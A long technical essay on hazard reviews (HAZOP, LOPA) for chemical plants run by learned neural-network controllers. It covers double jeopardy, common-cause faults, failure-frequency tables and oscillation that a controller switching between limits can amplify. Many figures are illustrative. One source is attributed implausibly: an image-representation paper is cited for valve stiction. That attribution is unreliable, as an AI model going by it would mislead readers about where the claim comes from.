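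Bounding the increasing and decreasing parts separately can make the box much too large. Suppose the heat released at a valve opening x, from 0 to 1, is x − x². It is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.25 with the valve half open. The increasing part, x, is at most 1, and the decreasing part, −x², is at most 0, so the bound is 1, four times the true peak. This bound shows that the heat released may be higher between the extremes, but an engineer relying on it could reject a safe plant. Splitting the valve's range into smaller pieces tightens the bound but requires more runs.

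Some researchers instead include the network in the calculation and bound only the outputs it would give. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 review, lists system size and the limited range of properties engineers can express among the unsolved problems. In the benchmarks of *Closing the Loop* (2026), most of the looseness in the bounds came from the model of the moving system rather than the neural controller, although those controllers were small. A plant with a poorly known process model would therefore gain little from a detailed analysis of its network. The result would also apply only to the version of the network analysed, whereas the black-box result still holds after retraining.

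### Letting a simulator try the combinations

A HAZOP team that can't calculate a reachable set can still run many cases in a simulator. Mokhtarname and colleagues did this for a plant that makes polystyrene. They varied the size and combination of the causes of deviation, then trained neural networks on the simulated results to predict severity. During a meeting, the team can then get a predicted severity for almost any combination without waiting for a new simulation.

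This makes it practical to examine combinations, but it uses one learned model to check another. A network that predicts severity can be wrong about conditions unlike its training runs, just as a learned controller can. It would be sensible to use its predictions to choose cases, then run the worst of them in the full simulator.

Random sampling can also miss a small dangerous region. Suppose harm occurs only when three particular valves are all in the top tenth of their travel. One random setting in a thousand meets that condition, so a thousand random runs would have a 37% chance of missing it. A single run with all three valves fully open finds it. A simulation study needs both kinds of run, because testing only the extremes would miss something like the methane band, which covers nearly a fifth of the valve's travel and is easier to find with random settings.

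Danko and colleagues mapped where their glycol reactor settles, oscillates or is unstable, with cooling flow on one axis and propylene oxide feed on the other. For two outputs at steady values, this map is close to a complete test of the black-box claim, and it shows that the bad regions are not all at the edges. Nobody can draw the same map for ten outputs. In their earlier paper, Danko and colleagues left simultaneous deviations to future work and suggested random sampling for them.

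All of this needs a process model that stays valid during an upset, and many plants don't have one. Janošovský, Danko and colleagues (2018) report in *Computer Aided HAZOP Study Implementation Bottlenecks in Chemical Industry* that industry has been slow to accept automated HAZOP tools.

### Physical limits and software clamps

The result of any of these tests depends on which limits the team assumes. A physical limit comes from the equipment, such as the bore of a valve, an orifice plate in the line, a mechanical stop on the valve stem or the capacity of a pump. A software clamp is a setting in the control system that keeps the output from going above a maximum or below a minimum. Anyone with access to the setting can change it without changing the equipment, and if the clamp runs on the same computer as the learned controller, one fault can affect both.

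An article from ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, makes a similar distinction for security. It assumes that an attacker could compromise any control loop, SIS function or operator response to an alarm, but not mechanical devices such as relief valves. The SIS deserves more credit when the concern is a learned controller, because there is no attacker trying to defeat it. A clamp in the BPCS deserves less credit than a mechanical stop, and the worksheet should record which the plant has.

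Physical limits can change too. The flow of liquid through a fully open valve rises roughly with the square root of the pressure drop across it. If the drop goes from 4 to 5 bar, an inlet valve that passed 70 m³ an hour will pass about 78. A relief valve may also be too small if several control outputs are wrong at once. Iaiani and colleagues note that engineers typically size relief valves without considering deliberate manipulation of the controls, and recommend checking the sizes against it. The same check would make sense where one learned controller can add heat and cut cooling at the same time.

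Clamping each output separately still allows the bad combinations. In the column table, no flow moves by more than 10%, so clamps of plus and minus 10% would permit every row, including those that empty the reflux drum and the reboiler. To exclude those two, engineers could clamp the difference between boilup and reflux to keep the top product between, say, 45 and 55 units. They would need another limit on the flows themselves to prevent flooding.

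The difference between two large flows is hard to control accurately. If the true boilup is 1% above its measured value, the extra 3.2 units raise the top product from 50 to 53.2. At most 50 of these units can be light component, so the purity falls from 99% to 94% or less without triggering the clamp. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle found the same weakness in simulation. To raise the top composition by one unit, their controller commanded large, nearly equal changes in reflux and boilup. When reflux changed by 20% more than commanded and boilup by 20% less, both compositions reached about 6 before settling.

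They removed most of this sensitivity by having the controller set the top product flow directly, along with boilup, and letting the drum's level control adjust the reflux. The same 20% errors then did little harm. This also makes clamping easier, because an ordinary limit on one output now caps the top product. But the arrangement depends on the level control working, so that loop would need its own row in the HAZOP.

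Limiting a setpoint does not limit the valve. If engineers cap the setpoint a learned controller sends to a flow loop at 120 m³ an hour, a dead flow meter can still make the loop open its valve fully and pass 180 m³ an hour. The team needs the 120 figure for when the learned controller is the cause and the 180 figure for when the flow loop is.

The gap is wider when the setpoint is a temperature. A cap of 125 °C does not directly limit the steam flow. If the feed is very cold or the reboiler is fouled, the loop may open the steam valve fully to reach a temperature well below the cap. For a hazard that depends on steam flow, such as flooding, the actuator limit is still a fully open valve.

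## Are several wrong outputs one failure or double jeopardy?

Several wrong outputs count as one failure if a single controller, sensor or training mistake caused them all. The double-jeopardy rule lets a HAZOP team leave out unrelated failures that happen to coincide, and the published definitions do not extend it to failures with a shared cause. Some teams still apply the rule to any scenario in which two things go wrong, so they will drop cases where a learned controller gets several outputs wrong at once without discussing them.

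### A rule about coincidences

The term "double jeopardy" comes from law, where it means trying a person twice for the same offence. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego's *Przeoczone zagrożenie* (2025), an article from Poland's technical inspection office, traces how process engineers adopted it. The 1997 edition of API 521, the American Petroleum Institute's widely used guide to relief valves and other overpressure protection, told designers not to assume that two independent causes of overpressure occur together. Causes are independent if no process, mechanical or electrical link connects them, or if enough time separates them. The 2014 edition kept this wording almost unchanged under the heading "Double Jeopardy".

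In his 2003 handbook for hazard-review teams, Nigel Hyatt defined double jeopardy and noted that events with a common cause do not qualify. The Center for Chemical Process Safety defined it in 2014 as two independent initiating events (LOPA's term for causes), or other revealed failures, occurring at the same time. A revealed failure is one that the plant's staff would notice almost immediately.

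Without a rule like this, a review would take far too long, because a plant with 100 recorded causes has 4,950 pairs of them. The Process Improvement Institute adds that a plant with enough protection against each of two causes very likely has plenty for the rare occasions when both occur. In its view, engineers invented the rule to save teams from spending time on such pairs, but promoted it too much.

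Cheresources' *An Introduction To The Concept Of Double Jeopardy In Process Safety*, a process engineer's blog post, describes a distillation column whose condenser loses its cooling water in a partial power failure. The blogger says the relief valve doesn't also need to be large enough for a reboiler steam valve that fails fully open at that moment, because the two events are unrelated. Designing for every such pair would also be expensive, since it would require huge relief valves and flares, and an oversized relief valve tends to chatter, opening and closing rapidly. Some readers replied that many disasters began with two supposedly unrelated failures.

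The blogger's answer is reasonable for an ordinary column, but it would be wrong for a column where one learned controller set both the cooling water and the steam, because one bad calculation could cut the cooling and open the steam valve.

### Two valves on one controller

Urząd Dozoru Technicznego uses an example vessel to show how a small design change can turn double jeopardy into a single failure. The vessel is rated for 10 bar, and two sources at 50 and 60 bar feed it continuously. In the original design, a pressure controller throttles one feed and a separate reducing valve throttles the other. If either fails open, the pressure rises, an alarm sounds, and operators can shut off that feed for repair. The relief valve has to handle only the larger of the two flows.

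In the modified design, one pressure controller moves the valves on both feeds. One fault can open both valves, so the relief valve must handle their combined flow. If the open valves pass 10 and 8 tonnes an hour (invented figures), the required relief capacity rises from 10 to 18 tonnes an hour.

This example doesn't depend on how the controller calculates its output, so it applies equally to a learned controller. The controller's signals reach both valves through electrical connections, which are among the process, mechanical and electrical links in API 521, although a strict reader might object that a neural network is not itself such a link. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego would add procedural links to the list. If an operator skips a procedure step that calls for opening several valves, all of them stay shut, and the article counts this as one initiating event.

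The 2014 edition of API 521 also tells designers to treat a latent failure, one that nobody has noticed, as an existing condition, not a separate cause. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives a shutoff valve stuck open and a plugged bypass line as examples. Either can stay hidden as long as the plant runs normally.

A flaw left over from training can stay hidden in the same way. With the retrained column controller, one low temperature reading was enough to flood the column. The flaw had been in the network since engineers installed it, so the sensor fault is the only new event, even though a team might count the bad sensor and the bad network as two failures.

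### How far teams take the rule

H2Tools (2025), a hydrogen-safety website, describes a facility where the review team discarded many scenarios because they required more than one failure. A newly hired process safety coordinator objected. The team leader told her that the facility had worked this way for years, and that none of its many auditors and government inspectors had challenged it.

The team had probably misread the rule in a more basic way. H2Tools defends the coordinator because many scenarios need two or more layers of protection. A scenario in which a cause occurs and the protections then fail is not double jeopardy, and the Process Improvement Institute explains that a HAZOP normally examines such scenarios. A team that discards every scenario in which a safeguard also has to fail has few serious ones left.

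Paul Baybutt took nearly the opposite position in a 2013 journal article, *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis*, and Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* sets out the argument briefly. For example, two distillation columns may send their overhead streams to a shared system. If the level controller on one column fails, the shared system receives more liquid than usual. If both fail, it may receive more than it can handle. A team could mistake this for double jeopardy if it didn't know that one control engineer had entered a wrong setpoint for both controllers. Dependent failures like these "reduce to a single failure", so the two together can be as likely as one alone.

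Primatech also argues that protection against single failures is not always enough. More reliable level controllers would not correct the wrong setpoint. The team may also have judged the failure of one controller too mild to need protection, which leaves no protection when both fail. Even independent failures can be worth considering, although they are usually less likely.

A learned controller can affect two valves, just as the engineer affected two level controllers, but its mistake may be harder to find. Anyone can compare a setpoint on a screen with the design value, whereas a wrong response in a network appears only under the conditions that trigger it.

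### Cases the team has seen before

When several failures share a cause, the Process Improvement Institute lists the shared cause instead of the individual failures. In its example, two pumps feed a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks up large molecules under high pressure. If one pump stops, production falls. If both stop, very hot liquid at about 100 bar can flow back into a feed tank at about 10 bar. Some teams list the second pump as a safeguard against a random failure of the first. But when one power cut can stop both, nearly all teams write "power loss" as the cause, and the second pump no longer counts as a safeguard.

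The same reasoning applies to the column. If one learned controller sets both the reflux and steam flows, the team should name that controller as the cause and should not count a correct reflux response as a safeguard against too much steam.

For failures with no obvious common cause, the Process Improvement Institute rejects a blanket rule. It tells teams not to try to find every double-jeopardy scenario, which HAZOP can't do, but to discuss any that seem credible. Its main example is the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia. During a startup, an overly concentrated solution reached a vessel called the residue treater, which staff had failed to fill with solvent beforehand. The temperature interlock was in bypass, and the relief valve was too small for the runaway reaction. The company had not done a HAZOP of the startup procedure.

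The two initial mistakes had different causes, but they may not have been fully independent. The Process Improvement Institute estimates that fatigue can make human error 20 times as likely. If everyone on site is tired during a startup, a particular pair of errors becomes 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely, but the pair still appears negligible in a calculation using the normal rates.

This approach depends heavily on operators' memory. The institute lets operators raise a double-jeopardy scenario because, if they think of it, it has probably happened to one of them. Very few operators have worked with a learned controller, and the published accounts of such controllers describe no incidents. A team can still see from the control drawings that one controller sets several outputs, which is a better reason to discuss joint errors than someone remembering one.

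### How often two loops fail together

Suppose two independent control loops each fail 0.1 times a year, and operators need eight hours to find and repair each fault. During the eight hours after loop A fails, the chance that loop B also fails is 0.1 × 8/8760, or about 0.00009. Loop A fails 0.1 times a year, so this sequence occurs about 0.000009 times a year. The reverse sequence is equally likely:

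2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/8760 = 0.000018 times a year, or about once in 55,000 years.

If one shared fault makes both outputs wrong and occurs 0.1 times a year, it is about 5,500 times as frequent as the coincidence of two independent faults. The 0.1 is the usual LOPA figure for a control loop, used here so that the two cases can be compared. Nobody has measured the rate for learned controllers.

| How both outputs become wrong | Times a year | About once in |
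|---|---|---|
| Two independent faults, each lasting 4 hours | 0.000009 | 110,000 years |
| Two independent faults, each lasting 8 hours | 0.000018 | 55,000 years |
| Two independent faults, each lasting a week | 0.0004 | 2,600 years |
| Two independent faults, hidden for six months on average | 0.01 | 100 years |
| One shared fault | 0.1 | 10 years |

Urząd Dozoru Technicznego does the four-hour calculation for its vessel and gets the same answer. When it leaves out how quickly operators notice the fault, it gets 0.01 a year, which it considers too frequent to ignore. So the rule depends on quick repair as well as independence. A controller that compensates for a sticking valve may hide the fault for longer, making overlap with a second fault more likely.

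The Process Improvement Institute puts the chance of truly simultaneous failures at around 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about five times the eight-hour figure but a thousandth of 0.1.

In the settling tank example, an operator who needs half an hour can stop an overflow if only the inlet valve or only the outlet valve goes wrong, but not if both do, because the tank then overfills in 26 minutes. The next table uses the same failure probabilities as the earlier LOPA example, except that the operator always fails when there is too little time.

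| What goes wrong | Times a year | Chance that the operator fails | Chance that the safety system fails | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve opens fully | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Outlet valve shuts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Both, by coincidence | 0.000018 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00000018 |
| Both, through one controller | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With separate controllers, the coincidence adds about a tenth of a percent to the total, so the team loses almost nothing by leaving it out. If one controller drives both valves, the joint error adds five times as much as the two ordinary rows combined. Not every controller error would move both valves in the harmful direction, but if one in five did, the joint row would still equal the other two combined.

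Some engineers would replace the rule with numbers like these. *Quantification of Double Contingencies in Overpressure Design Philosophy By Fault Tree Analysis* proposes using fault trees to decide when a double-jeopardy case becomes credible. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego suggests that each company set a frequency below which teams may drop a scenario. A group of dependent causes would count as one event, and the company could still examine a rarer scenario if its consequences were extreme.

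### Does shared logic fail a hundred times less often?

When several control loops can each start the same accident, a LOPA team often adds up their frequencies. Ten loops at 0.1 a year each give a total of one a year. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a 2024 conference paper, suggests that such totals can be unrealistically high. It proposes relaxing the sum when the loops share a logic solver, because the solver fails at least a hundred times less often than the sensors and valves. The paper compares the simple sum with a fault tree that includes the shared solver.

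At the hundred-to-one figure, the computer causes 0.001 of each loop's 0.1 failures a year. The sensors and valves of ten loops still cause 0.99 failures a year, so counting the computer once instead of ten times only lowers the total from 1 to 0.991. One failure a year may well be too high, but more likely because 0.1 is a cautious figure for each loop than because the computer is counted ten times.

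If a shared computer fails 0.001 times a year, its failures are about 55 times as frequent as overlaps between two independent eight-hour faults. When two loops on that computer go wrong together, the computer is therefore a more likely explanation than coincidence, unless nearly all of its failures leave the outputs in a safe position.

Designers do try to arrange that, but it doesn't always work. An old ICI safety newsletter, archived by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes a microprocessor that was supposed to switch off all its output signals if the power failed for more than 20 seconds. Instead it "opened all valves and restarted all pumps". A team that assigned a separate failure to each valve and pump would have dismissed this as extremely improbable.

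The hundred-to-one figure may also make the computer look more reliable than it is. ARIA (2015), a review from the French government's accident database, cites reliability records in which processing hardware accounts for 8% of all failures between 1981 and 2009. At 0.1 loop failures a year, 8% would be 0.008 failures a year, eight times the figure from the 2024 paper. The comparison is rough because the two sources may count different equipment.

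Neither figure covers working hardware that calculates a wrong output. On an ordinary control computer, each loop has its own setpoint and tuning, so a tuning mistake in the steam loop does not change the reflux calculation. A learned controller for the column calculates the steam and reflux flows in one network. The share of its errors that affects both flows could be far above 1%, and nobody has published a number.

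A spare computer doesn't help with this kind of error. Plants often run control computers in pairs, with a hot standby that takes over if the main one breaks down, but Kenexis warns that hot standby is not redundancy. With a learned controller, a standby that has the same network and receives the same readings will calculate the same wrong output.

Separate learned controllers for the two valves would help only if engineers also kept the controllers' errors independent. If they trained both on a simulator that underestimates flooding, both could be wrong in the same upset. The Process Improvement Institute describes a similar problem in aviation. When one mechanic worked on several engines of an aircraft on the same day, a single mistake could end up in all of them, and the engines sometimes failed within minutes of each other. The US aviation regulator responded by requiring airlines to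 stagger the work. Plants could likewise install retrained versions of the two controllers on different days, although this would not remove an error both had learned from the simulator.

A learned controller would have to make a joint error only once in 55,000 years for that error to be as rare as the coincidence. The record of an identical product elsewhere could in principle support a low rate. *Worked Example 4*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), assumes digital chiller controllers with more than 5,000 unit-years of operation on the same hardware and operating-system versions, without a software error. By the usual statistics, such a record would put the error rate below about 0.0006 a year with 95% confidence, but that limit is still more than 30 times the coincidence rate. No published record for a learned controller comes close to 5,000 error-free unit-years, and retraining creates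 a new version with no record.

A LOPA team could not claim such a low rate anyway, because the lowest rate that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system, 0.088 a year, is about 4,800 times the coincidence rate. *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, from the training firm Petro Solutions, describes a similarly cautious approach to protections, in which the team assumes that if one loop fails, every other loop on the same logic solver has failed too. Under that approach, a team that names a learned controller as the cause cannot count any loop on the same computer as protection against it.

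### Applying the rule to particular cases

For a learned controller, the team has to ask whether one event led to the other, or whether something earlier led to both.

| What goes wrong | Connection | How the rules classify it |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor reads low, and the controller raises reflux and steam | Both flows depend on that reading | One failure |
| Very cold feed arrives, and the controller adds too little steam | The feed took the controller outside its training data | One failure, as frequent as the cold feed |
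| Two controllers trained on the same simulator err in the same upset | The simulator's error is in both | One failure |
| The controller opens the steam valve, and the safety system does not shut off the steam | The safety system is a safeguard | An ordinary HAZOP scenario |
| The condenser loses its cooling water, and the steam valve happens to jam open | None | Double jeopardy, if operators would quickly notice either fault |

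The classification in the last row would change if the learned controller, rather than a jammed valve, raised the steam. Loss of cooling changes the temperatures in the column, and the controller reacts to them. The illustrative controller adds 1.5% steam for each degree of warming at the upper tray and removes 2% for each degree at the lower one. A rise of 4 °C at the upper tray alone would increase the steam by 6%, but the same rise at both trays would cut it by 2%. If the controller adds steam because the cooling failed, the two events are linked, and the blogger's argument for a smaller relief valve no longer applies. The team needs to know how the controller responds before it can treat the cooling failure and the extra steam as unrelated.

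Teams often don't ask whether several wrong outputs are one failure or double jeopardy. Urząd Dozoru Technicznego finds that many participants reject multiple-failure scenarios too hastily. It also notes that a team's interpretation of the double jeopardy rule depends on its members, because engineers with a relief-valve background follow API 521 while others may not know it. *When the Fail Open Valve Fails Closed* presents incidents caused by hazards that review teams had disregarded as improbable or impossible.

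Outside reviewers sometimes catch a false claim of independence. ABB's *Beyond LOPA*, a case study from a company that sells such reviews, describes a LOPA for a batch reactor in Britain that treated two instrumented protections as independent when they were not. Together they appeared to perform well beyond the highest level in the safety standards, and a regulatory inspector readily noticed the flaw. If a team leaves out a joint controller error, an inspector has no implausible number to notice.

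In many plants the double-jeopardy rule may never come up. *Beyond HAZOP* (2018) points out that companies divide large plants into separate studies, often for management reasons or convenience, and that each study pairs individual causes with deviations. Reflux and steam may be in different nodes, and a larger learned controller may move valves covered by several studies. Each team would then record one wrong flow and assume the rest of the plant was behaving normally.

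## Would a HAZOP catch a controller that oscillates or becomes unstable?

A HAZOP can catch a controller that oscillates or becomes unstable, but the usual entries don't prompt for it, so someone on the team has to think of it. The team may also underestimate the consequences. If a process tends to overshoot, a valve that swings between its limits can push it several times further from normal than a valve stuck at either limit. Reinforcement learning often produces controllers that swing like this, and most of the research on preventing it uses robots or textbook problems rather than chemical plants.

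A loop oscillates, or cycles, when the controller output and the process swing back and forth without settling. It is unstable if the swings grow. The valve's limits eventually stop that growth, so an unstable loop often ends up cycling between those limits unless a trip stops the plant first.

### How cycling gets onto a worksheet

Suppose the steam valve on the distillation column normally stands 50% open and begins to swing between 30% and 70% every ten minutes. A team that applies "more" and "less" to the steam flow would record a controller fault under both. Each row would describe a valve that moves one way and stays there, so neither would cover the effects of steam flow that keeps alternating between too much and too little.

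Timing guide words might also help a team find oscillation. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC 61882, 2016), the international guide to the method, adds "early", "late", "before" and "after" to the basic list. A University of Idaho table of common combinations of parameters and guide words includes "too late", "too soon" and "wrong time". These suit the steps of a batch or a procedure. A team could also use "late" to ask about a controller that reacts too slowly, a common cause of cycling, but the word doesn't suggest repeated swings. The table mentions frequency only under vibrations, and its entries for flow include high, low, no and reverse flow, but not a flow that keeps changing.

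The simplest remedy is to add a deviation such as "fluctuating flow". Broomfield's classes of computer failure already include an actuator that hunts. The extra row is quick to write, but its consequence is harder to fill in because it depends on how the process responds to repeated changes.

Alarms have a similar gap. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (Desborough and Miller) lists the alarms that plants commonly set on a controller. The output alarms are "high, low, or frozen", much like the HAZOP entries. A valve that swings between 30% and 70% would probably set off none of them. The list also includes an alarm on how fast the measurement changes, which might catch the swing if the cycle is quick enough.

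### Many ordinary loops already cycle

Cycling is common without any learned controller. The most recent summary of loop surveys, the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* (2019), puts the share of industrial loops with satisfactory or optimal performance at only 40% on average. That figure may rest partly on older surveys, the largest of which is Honeywell's from about 2000. Desborough and Miller report its results for 26,000 PID controllers:

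| Rating | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop (in manual, or output at a limit, for over 30% of the time) | 36% |

The survey usually rated loops "fair" or "poor" if they cycled unacceptably or were too sluggish, so it gives no separate figure for cycling. At most about a third of all the controllers, or half of those in automatic, fell into those two groups. Some of the other loops may have been in manual because they cycled, since switching a loop to manual is the quickest way to stop the cycling.

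In *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools*, Hägglund names sensor faults, sticking valves and bad tuning as reasons for poor control. Sticking valves seem to be especially common. In *Managing the Performance of Control Loops with Valve Stiction*, Patwardhan, Bakri and colleagues list 20 loops in one process area that cycled with periods of 2 to 20 minutes. Monitoring software found a sticking valve in most of them.

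*Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment* (2026) explains that friction in a sticking valve holds the stem still while the controller's output changes a little, then the stem breaks free and jumps. Suppose a flow loop needs its valve 51% open, but the valve can rest only at 50% or 52%. At 50% the flow is too low, so integral action slowly raises the output until the valve jumps to 52%. The flow is then too high, so the output falls slowly until the valve jumps back. The cycle continues even though the controller is working correctly.

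A learned controller without integral action might leave the valve at 50% with a small error uncorrected. If it sends setpoints to ordinary flow loops, those loops can still cycle, and its input readings will then cycle too. *Optimal Transport Image Representation* notes that plants rarely measure the actual valve position, so the screen may not show where the cycling began.

Maintenance can cause a control loop to oscillate. Desborough and Miller describe an environmental team that tightened the packing around leaking valve stems. Weeks later, operators complained of sluggish control and oscillation, and the control engineer had the packing loosened again.

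Loops can also cycle because they disturb each other. According to Power Magazine, if several loops keep one another cycling, putting any one of them in manual stops them all, but if one faulty loop is disturbing the others, only putting that loop in manual stops the cycling. This test is less useful with one learned controller on the column, because putting the whole controller in manual stops both of its outputs and doesn't show which one sustained the cycle.

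### When swinging is worse than staying at a limit

Weak pushes can build up large oscillations in some processes if they come at the right moments, as they do on a child's swing. How large the oscillations get depends on the damping ratio, z, which describes how quickly they die out when nothing drives them. At z = 0 they never die out, and at z = 1 or more the process doesn't overshoot.

The usual model for overshoot is a second-order response, in which a process variable moves like a weight on a spring. If the input changes once and stays there, the variable passes its final value, comes back, and swings around it in smaller and smaller steps. Each overshoot is a fixed fraction, q, of the distance from the previous turning point to the final value:

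q = exp(−πz / √(1 − z²))

For z = 0.1, q is 0.73.

Suppose a learned controller sets the jacket temperature of a reactor that normally runs at 90 °C. Engineers have limited the setpoint so that the reactor settles at 93 °C when the setpoint is at its maximum and 87 °C when it is at its minimum. The damping ratio is 0.1, half an oscillation takes five minutes, and the contents become dangerous at 100 °C (all figures are illustrative).

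If the setpoint stays at its maximum, the reactor overshoots to 95.2 °C and then settles at 93 °C. A HAZOP team that checked "fails high" with a good simulator would see that the reactor stays well below 100 °C. But the controller could instead switch to the opposite limit at every turning point.

| Time | Setpoint since the last turning point | Temperature at the new turning point |
|---|---|---|
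| 5 minutes | Maximum | 95.2 °C |
| 10 minutes | Minimum | 81.0 °C |
| 15 minutes | Maximum | 101.7 °C |
| 20 minutes | Minimum | 76.3 °C |
| 25 minutes | Maximum | 105.2 °C |

At 95.2 °C, the reactor is 8.2 °C above its new target of 87 °C, so it overshoots by 0.73 × 8.2, or about 6 °C, and falls to about 81 °C. That is 12 °C below its next target of 93 °C, so it then overshoots by nearly 9 °C. The swings grow until damping removes as much from each one as the switch adds.

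If P is the final peak as a multiple of the steady change that one limit produces, then P = 1 + q(P + 1), which gives P = (1 + q)/(1 − q). For this reactor, P is 6.4, so the temperature approaches 109 °C. No other sequence of setpoints within the cap can push the temperature further in this model.

| Damping ratio | Constant limit, settled | Constant limit, first peak | Switching at every turning point |
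|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.73 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row has no excess because a process without overshoot doesn't go past its target, and reversing the input only moves it back towards normal. In the earlier example of a vessel with two heaters, no pattern of switching can move the temperature further than leaving both heaters at their limit, so constant extremes are enough to find the largest deviation in plants like that.

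The formula assumes the limits are equally far above and below normal. If normal operation is already at the minimum, the controller can only add heat, and the final peak for z = 0.1 is 1/(1 − q), or 3.7. That is still more than twice the peak from a constant maximum.

An ordinary delay can make a faulty controller switch at exactly the moments that make the swings largest. Suppose the controller sends the maximum setpoint whenever the reading is below 90 °C and the minimum whenever it is above, which is the correct direction. If the reading arrives 2.5 minutes late, it rises past 90 °C just as the reactor temperature peaks, and only then does the controller switch to the minimum. The timing doesn't have to be exact. The swings still settle at about 3.7 times the steady change if the switching period is 20% too long, and at about 2.1 times if it is 20% too short.

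These limits also apply to an unstable controller, as long as the reactor would be stable without it. If the process itself is unstable, as the glycol reactor in the study by Danko and colleagues was under some conditions, the limits may not exist. A controller that acts in the wrong direction can also run away without cycling.

A controller with several outputs can cause a larger deviation than a controller with one. In a linear model, the effects of the outputs add up. If a second output affects the reactor as much as the first and switches in step with it, the largest deviation doubles from 19 °C to 38 °C.

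### Where plants overshoot

When a learned controller sends setpoints to ordinary loops, those loops can overshoot, and their damping depends on their tuning. For a loop with integral-only control of a process with a single lag, quadrupling the loop controller's gain halves the damping ratio. If the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the largest deviation that switching the setpoint can cause rises from 1.39 to 2.6 times the steady change, even though the learned controller hasn't changed.

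Desborough and Miller describe how such a change might go unnoticed. An operator on the night shift changes a controller's gain to suit maximum throughput. The day shift doesn't know about the change and wants to save energy. Alarms warn that the measurement is changing too fast, so the operator puts the loop in manual and makes one adjustment after another.

Recycles are another source of overshoot. If a plant returns unreacted material to the feed, a disturbance can pass through the reactor and the separation section and reach the reactor again. Heat integration, in which one stream heats another, creates a similar path for temperature changes. A disturbance that returns in phase with the original swing reinforces it.

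*A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (2026) shows this in 2,016 simulated runs, which combine seven plants, six upsets and 48 settings of controller tuning and analyser delay. In 82 runs (4.1%), the plant ended in a limit cycle, a swing that continues at a constant size. Most of these runs used one design with a pumparound, which usually takes liquid from a column, cools it and returns it. The number of runs ending in a limit cycle rose from 3 of 288 with no pumparound to 53 at the highest pumparound fraction, 0.7.

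None of the 2,016 runs ended with a controller saturated, or stuck at its limit, so "fails high" and "fails low" would not describe any of these outcomes. Fifty of the 82 limit cycles followed a 20% increase in throughput, which many plants would treat as a normal change in operating rate.

Damping was low even in runs that settled, with a median ratio of 0.166, compared with 0.036 in runs with limit cycles. By the formula above, switching could drive a simple process with a damping ratio of 0.166 to 3.9 times its steady change. But the ratio alone doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of run. If one run of each kind were picked at random, the run with the limit cycle would have the lower ratio about 87% of the time.

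A HAZOP team may find it hard to predict cycling from the design alone. The same study trained classifiers to predict it and tested them on combinations of plant and upset that were not in the training data. The classifier found only 14 of the 82 limit cycles when it used the design variables, with 15 false alarms. It found 60 when it used the early part of each run, with five false alarms. This favours running a simulation over judging from the drawings, although the result comes from one set of simulated plants.

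### Harm from small swings

A cycle can do damage even if it never reaches a dangerous temperature or pressure. Metal that repeatedly heats and cools can crack from fatigue. A ten-minute cycle repeats 144 times a day, so a heat exchanger that could withstand 10,000 temperature swings of that size (an invented figure) would reach its limit in about 70 days. Every swing would look harmless on a worksheet that recorded only the highest temperature.

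A controller that cycles also wears the valves it moves. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, warn that rapid changes in a learned controller's output can greatly shorten the life of components. Wear could also make a valve stick, which could add to the cycling.

Larger swings may repeatedly trip the plant. Suppose the controller causes a trip each day for a week because staff restart the plant without finding the fault. A LOPA row that counts this as one event would allow for only one demand on the safety system instead of seven. Seven demands are probably less than seven times as likely as one to include a failure of the safety system, because a system that worked on Monday is likely to work on Tuesday. But the plant also restarts seven times, and the Bayer CropScience explosion happened during a startup.

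### Why learned controllers switch between extremes

Reinforcement learning can produce switching even when training has gone well. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) studied why trained policies so often choose the largest or smallest action available, which engineers call bang-bang control.

The answer depends partly on the reward. Suppose the output can range from −1 to 1, and each unit of output improves the future reward by 0.3. The best output, a, then depends on the reward's penalty for using it.

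| Charge for the output | What the controller maximises | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3a | 1, the upper limit |
| The square of the output | 0.3a − a² | 0.15 |
| The size of the output | 0.3a − \|a\| | 0 |

If output carries no penalty and each extra unit brings a benefit of 0.3, the best output is the upper limit. When conditions change and the benefit becomes −0.3, the best output jumps to the lower limit. If the benefit is close to zero, the theory doesn't specify an output, and a controller may switch very rapidly between the limits. This argument assumes that the output affects the process in proportion to its size, which is only roughly true of many valves.

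Seyde and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with four learning algorithms. They replaced the usual policy, which can output any action in the range, with one limited to the two extremes. The restricted policies generally performed about as well. The unrestricted policies also tended to converge on extreme actions, particularly in tasks such as walking.

Spielberg and colleagues trained their column controller using a reward of the first kind, with no penalty for moving the reflux or boilup. Nothing in the reward discouraged switching between extremes, though that doesn't prove that the controller did so. Gu and colleagues saw violent swings when they used a similar reward.

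Penalizing large or sudden moves reduces switching but can hurt performance. In tasks where rewards were rare, Seyde and colleagues found that the penalty discouraged ordinary policies from exploring, and these policies learned to do almost nothing. On one walking task with frequent rewards, the policies trained with a penalty also scored worse by the original measure.

Extreme actions caused little trouble in these tests, even with delayed or stuck sensors. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robots' mechanics smoothed out the jumps. A large column would similarly smooth out the effect of a valve that switched every few seconds, so the valve would wear out while the products hardly changed. Slower switching, close to the column's natural period, would be more dangerous.

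### Smoother controllers can still cycle

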